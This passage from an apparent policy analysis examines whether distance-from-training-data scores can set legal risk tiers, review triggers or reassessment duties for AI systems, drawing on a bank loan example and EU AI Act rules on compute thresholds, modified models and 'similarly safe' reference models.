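If a loan officer's review costs €500 and prevents half of the errors, it avoids an average loss of €2,875 for an unfamiliar applicant and €375 for a familiar one, so only the unfamiliar applications are worth reviewing. For the cave photographs, a €500 review would always cost more than it saved, however unfamiliar the picture.

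The benefit comes entirely from the gap between 1.5% and 11.5%. In the runway tests, the detector made errors almost as often on images the ODD monitor accepted as on those it rejected. With a gap that small, the score would add little to what the regulator already knew about the use. A curve that converts distance into expected error, like the Fraunhofer Institute's, could show how large the gap is, but only for changes similar to those the developer tested.

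To fill in the table, the bank also needs to know how many unfamiliar applicants repaid. It has no repayment records for people over 70 because it has never lent to them. The 75-year-old applicant's large distance therefore shows only that the bank doesn't know how often the model would be wrong about people her age, not that the model is likely to be wrong about her.

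## Turning a distance score into a legal tier

A law could use a distance score in four ways:

- fix the tier of the whole system before release
- forbid reliance on a result unless its score is low enough
- send a decision with a high score to a person for review
- require a new assessment when the model or its use changes.

How well the score suits each job depends on whether the company knows it before release, whether others can reproduce it, whether it is tied to harm, how hard it is to manipulate, and how much it costs to compute and act on.

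### Four uses compared

| Use of the score | Known before release? | Reproducible? | Tied to harm? | Hard to manipulate? | Cheap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a system's tier | Only as a forecast | Only with an agreed forecast | Weakly | No | No, if the forecast is wrong |
| Condition of relying on a result | No, but known before anyone relies on it | Yes, with fixed data and method | For one narrow question | Only with audited data | If another test exists |
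| Review of one decision | No, but the false alarm rate is | Yes, if the company logs its inputs | Within a single use | Partly | If reviews are |
| Reassessment after a change | For planned changes | Yes, against a frozen baseline | Indirectly | Partly | Yes, if changes are rare |

Assigning a system one tier before release is closest to how the AI Act works, but it is also the approach a distance score suits worst. Suppose a lender's system enters the stricter tier if more than 2% of its applicants will lie beyond a set distance from the training data. If the lender expects 1.9% and the regulator expects 2.1%, they will assign different tiers, and neither can prove the other wrong before release. The score also doesn't measure how much harm an error would do.

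Using the score as a condition works when the company has another way to get an answer, as it does under REACH and ICH M7. At the bank, the condition would bar the 75-year-old from a loan unless a loan officer is allowed to decide instead.

A review trigger avoids that problem. The bank cannot know in advance who will apply, but conformal calibration lets it limit the share of ordinary applicants it sends to review. But the bank could not use those reviews to avoid the high-risk class. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the EU's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. The review would have to be an extra duty within that class.

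Deciding whether to reassess a system requires only a comparison with an earlier baseline. If 1% of the bank's 20,000 yearly applications normally lie beyond the threshold, that count of 200 would typically vary by about 14 by chance. A jump to 300 would be a clear sign that the applicants had changed. After a false alarm, the bank would do one unnecessary assessment, but no applicant would lose a loan because of it.

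### How one record can change the result

Suppose a law allows a company to rely on a prediction only if its leverage is within the chemists' usual limit. If the model has one descriptor with training values of 1 to 10, a prediction for the value 12 has a leverage of 0.61. The limit is 0.6, so the company could not rely on that prediction.

The company then adds a single record at 30, whose outcome nobody has checked. The mean of the 11 values is 7.73, and their squared deviations add up to about 628 instead of 82.5. The leverage of 12 becomes

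1/11 + (12 − 7.73)²/628 ≈ 0.12

and the limit becomes 3 × 2/11, or about 0.55. The value 12 now passes easily, as does everything up to about 24.6, although the company has no new evidence of accuracy near 12. Leverage does not depend on outcomes, so the result would be the same if the company had invented the outcome at 30. If it adds the record to the reference file without retraining, even the model stays the same.

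An auditor might catch this by applying the limit to the reference data too, since the new record has a leverage of 0.88. But if the company adds two records at 30, each has a leverage of 0.47 against a limit of 0.5, and both pass. The company can also leave the data alone and replace the descriptor with its logarithm, a routine step in modelling:

| Change | Leverage of 12 | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
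| None | 0.61 | 0.60 | Fails |
| One record at 30 | 0.12 | 0.55 | Passes |
| Two records at 30 | 0.09 | 0.50 | Passes |
| Logarithm of the descriptor | 0.30 | 0.60 | Passes |

The extra record affects a nearest-neighbour score less, but it may still change the limit. The average distance from 12 to its five nearest values is 4 with or without the record at 30. If the limit is the largest such average in the training data, the new record raises the limit from 3 to 22.

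### Closing the loopholes

A rule that fixes the representation would stop the company from switching to logarithms. Calculating the limit once from approved data and then fixing it would protect the nearest-neighbour test, because 12 would still score 4 against a limit of 3. To protect the leverage test, the regulator also has to control the reference data, because the extra record lowers the score itself.

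Auditors could require a source and a checked outcome for every reference record, and keep a dated copy of the file. The company should still be able to add data, since 20 careful measurements between 10 and 14 would be a good reason to let a case at 12 pass. But each addition would count as a change, so an auditor would recalculate the scores and check which cases had crossed the boundary.

The most direct remedy is to test accuracy near the boundary. An auditor would draw new cases with values between 10 and 14, obtain their true outcomes and compare the model's errors with those between 1 and 10. This test can detect a change in the relation beyond 10, whereas records at 30 cannot show what happens at 12. As in the TÜV Austria example, 59 random cases without an error would be enough for an error limit of 5%.

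This remedy is slow for the bank, which would have to lend to some applicants over 70 on a loan officer's judgement and wait to see whether they repay. With mortgages, that could take years. A regulator might therefore accept a review duty in the meantime and lift it once the repayment results are available.

### Who measures, and what they may see

The company holds the data and can calculate the score most easily, but it also benefits from a low score. An outside auditor must be able to repeat the calculation, which usually requires the reference data. Article 74 of the AI Act gives national authorities access to the training data of high-risk systems when they need it for their work.

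The EU's AI Office has its own powers over some systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets the office order access to these systems and explanations of them, require companies to keep data, and appoint independent experts and auditors. A bank that trained its own loan model would normally answer to a national authority.

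Making a score reproducible can conflict with protecting privacy. To recalculate leverage in the one-descriptor example, an auditor needs only the number of records, their mean and the sum of their squared deviations, none of which identifies anyone. But the auditor could not tell from those three numbers that a single record at 30 caused the change. A nearest-neighbour score makes isolated records easier to find, but it requires the individual records, and a distance of zero can reveal that someone's exact data are in the file. To limit this exposure, the auditor could check a sample of records on site, run the calculation on the company's computers and take away only the results.

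An auditor may also want to check whether the threshold mostly flags people of one ethnic group, which requires sensitive data. The July regulation extends an existing permission to use such data for detecting and correcting bias. The permission now covers providers and deployers of AI systems generally, but only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and under safeguards.

Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle if only the regulator sees the data, but they matter more once a dispute begins. In AI Office proceedings, a company may see the file under terms that protect others' business secrets, but the office may still use the information it needs to prove an infringement. Someone who challenges a distance score would need at least the formula, the limit and the features that contributed most to the distance.

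### Setting and contesting the threshold

No single distance can serve as a legal limit for every model. For a model with one descriptor, the usual leverage limit is 0.6 with ten records but 0.006 with a thousand. A law could instead set the highest acceptable error rate, or the largest share of ordinary cases that may go to review, and have companies derive the cutoff from audited examples. Levy and Perl's proposal also starts with an acceptable failure rate.

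That choice is political as well as technical. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, define tiers by expected harm and note that without regulation, the leading AI companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They favour numerical estimates of likelihood and severity where possible, and scenarios otherwise. Under their definition, a distance score could help estimate the likelihood of harm but could not define the tier.

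EU law already has a procedure for contesting a numerical threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a provider can challenge this:

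1. It sends its arguments together with the notice that its model meets the threshold, and it bears the burden of proof.
2. It can submit evidence such as benchmark results, but it can't rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add.
3. Its duties continue while the Commission decides.
4. Before a rejection, it sees a draft decision and has a right to be heard and to see its file.

The Commission can reverse its decision when the facts change, if it accepts the arguments. If the Commission designated a model on its own initiative, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

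A similar procedure for distance could let the bank show that its model is accurate for applicants over 70, even though they are far from the training data. It would suit disputes over a system's tier, where much is at stake, but not disputes over every flagged application. An applicant sent to a loan officer mainly needs a prompt decision, and arguing about her distance score would probably take longer than the officer's review.

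### Use, compute, revenue and capability

Regulators already use several simpler triggers. As of early December 2026, they compare as follows:

| Trigger | Example | When the company knows it | Link to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The AI Act's high-risk class | When it chooses the purpose | Direct, but the same for every case |
| Training compute | 10^25 operations in the AI Act | Before training | Indirect |
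| Revenue | $500 million a year in New York's RAISE Act | From its accounts | Indirect |
| Capability | "High-impact capabilities" in the AI Act | After tests, or as a forecast | Closer, but it depends on the tests |

The provider's own description matters most in determining a system's use. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that under draft guidelines from May 2026, a system presented as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses. A vague description therefore does not help a company avoid the high-risk class. The July regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

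Compute is easier to establish than distance, partly because it doesn't require the training examples or a choice of representation. Providers also plan it before a large training run, and the Commission expects them to estimate it then and report it to two significant figures. They must give notice within two weeks of learning that they will pass the threshold. But compute is a poor predictor of what a model will do, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated as more companies can afford that much compute.

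Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act, had assumed that the systemic-risk rules would cover only 5 to 15 providers. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months.

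Revenue reflects a company's ability to pay for compliance. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. An auditor can check revenue using ordinary accounts, but a small company with a dangerous model would fall below the threshold.

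Capability thresholds are most closely tied to the harms that worry regulators of general-purpose models. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission) calls for companies to define measurable risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Caputo and colleagues warn that capability tests give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, because it may be able to do more than testers observe. They can also miss danger in a model with uneven abilities.

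A distance score would do little to fix these weaknesses, since dangerous requests can be close to the training data. For the loan model, though, it can distinguish the 75-year-old from the 40-year-old, which none of the four triggers does.

### When a modified model counts as new

Some EU rules compare one version of a system or model with another, which is close to using a score as a trigger for reassessment. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, notes that a system can also move into a higher tier when someone repurposes it for a high-risk area.

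The July regulation contains another test of change. High-risk systems already in use when the postponed duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Suppose the bank starts using its loan model in 2026 and begins to receive much older applicants in 2028. Neither the design nor the purpose has changed, so on a plain reading neither test applies. A rise in distance scores could reveal the change in applicants, so prompting reassessment is one of the more useful roles for such a score.

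For general-purpose models, the rule depends on who makes the change. The European Commission (2025) treats everything the original provider does after the start of the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. An outside company becomes the provider of a modified model if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

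If the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, an outside company would have to use more than 2 × 10^25 to modify it before crossing that threshold. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The European Commission expects few modifications to reach these levels at present. Its *General FAQ* adds that the guidelines are not legally binding, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

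The compute threshold is easy to check, but it can miss important changes. Removing skills or knowledge from a model is generally much easier than adding them, so training with far less than a third of the original compute might weaken a model's safeguards. The original provider could also change its own model's behaviour a great deal without legally creating a new model, though it would still have to keep assessing systemic risk.

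### Measuring a change in behaviour

A study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre looked for a more direct measure. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose testing the original and the modified model, giving each a score for several broad capabilities, and adding up the differences:

d = |C₁ − C′₁| + |C₂ − C′₂| + … + |C_n − C′_n|

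In the formula, C₁ to C_n are the original model's scores and C′₁ to C′_n are the modified model's. The formula has the same parts as a distance-based tier, except that the reference is a model instead of a set of training examples. The study presents the researchers' own view, not the Commission's.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also considered using only the largest single difference. Suppose one modification raises four capabilities by 1 point each and another raises a single capability by 3 points. The first modification has the larger sum (4 versus 3) but the smaller largest difference (1 versus 3). They prefer the sum because it includes every change and because successive changes in the same direction add up.

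A company could evade a limit on how far a model may change by splitting a large change into smaller ones. If the limit is 3 points and the company makes two changes of 2 points in the same direction, each passes when compared with the previous version. But the second version is 4 points from the original and would fail if compared with it. A regulator would therefore have to fix the original model as the baseline, just as it would have to freeze the reference data for a distance score.

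Another option is to compare answers to individual multiple-choice questions, corrected for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, they would agree about 65% of the time even if their errors were unrelated. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is about 0.71, where 1 means complete agreement. The fuller version of κ uses the probabilities the models give to every option.

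The two methods can give different results. A modified model may answer many questions differently but be equally capable overall, or it may give the same answers to easier questions and do much better on harder ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability scores for general-purpose models because these scores depend less on the choice of questions. Neither method measures a model's tendencies, such as how readily it refuses a dangerous request, and the researchers leave that for future work.

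The study also leaves the threshold to policymakers. Compute, cost or the amount of new data could substitute for the change in behaviour and be easier to measure, but only after experiments show that the substitute predicts that change. For example, researchers could store several models' weights at 8, 6 and 4 bits of precision and measure how much their capability scores change at each level. The Joint Research Centre (2025) states that the collection containing this study informed the Commission's guidelines, but the guidelines adopted compute as their indicator.

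### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The Code of Practice reduces a company's duties when its model compares well with an earlier one. The earlier model can serve as a "safe reference model" if it was on the market before the chapter was published, or if it has been through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The company must also know enough about that model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

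A newer model is "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur
- the model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin, on tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk
- no known difference in its capabilities, tendencies or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

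This test works in one direction only, so a much weaker model can qualify however different it is. An ordinary distance score would count a large loss of ability as heavily as a large gain. The one-directional test suits risks such as cyberattacks, which grow with capability, but it would not suit the loan model, where a regulator fears a loss of accuracy.

A model that qualifies does not need an independent external evaluation for that risk. This saves time, since the European Commission text describes at least 20 working days as suitable for most evaluations. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company also need not update its report to the AI Office every six months, but it must still do so when something important changes, including when the model gets new tools or more computing time for each answer. Pacchiardi and colleagues would not count new tools as a change to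 the model itself, so a test of whether a model is "new" could miss a change that the Code treats as a reason to reassess.

The comparison has weaknesses that a distance-based rule would share. Models already on the market can become references without a full assessment under the Code. The Code also allows minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk, and does not expressly stop a company from using one qualifying model as the reference for the next, provided the first has completed its own assessment. Several small increases could then add up to a large one. However, if a reference turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another for the newer model or do all the work it had skipped.
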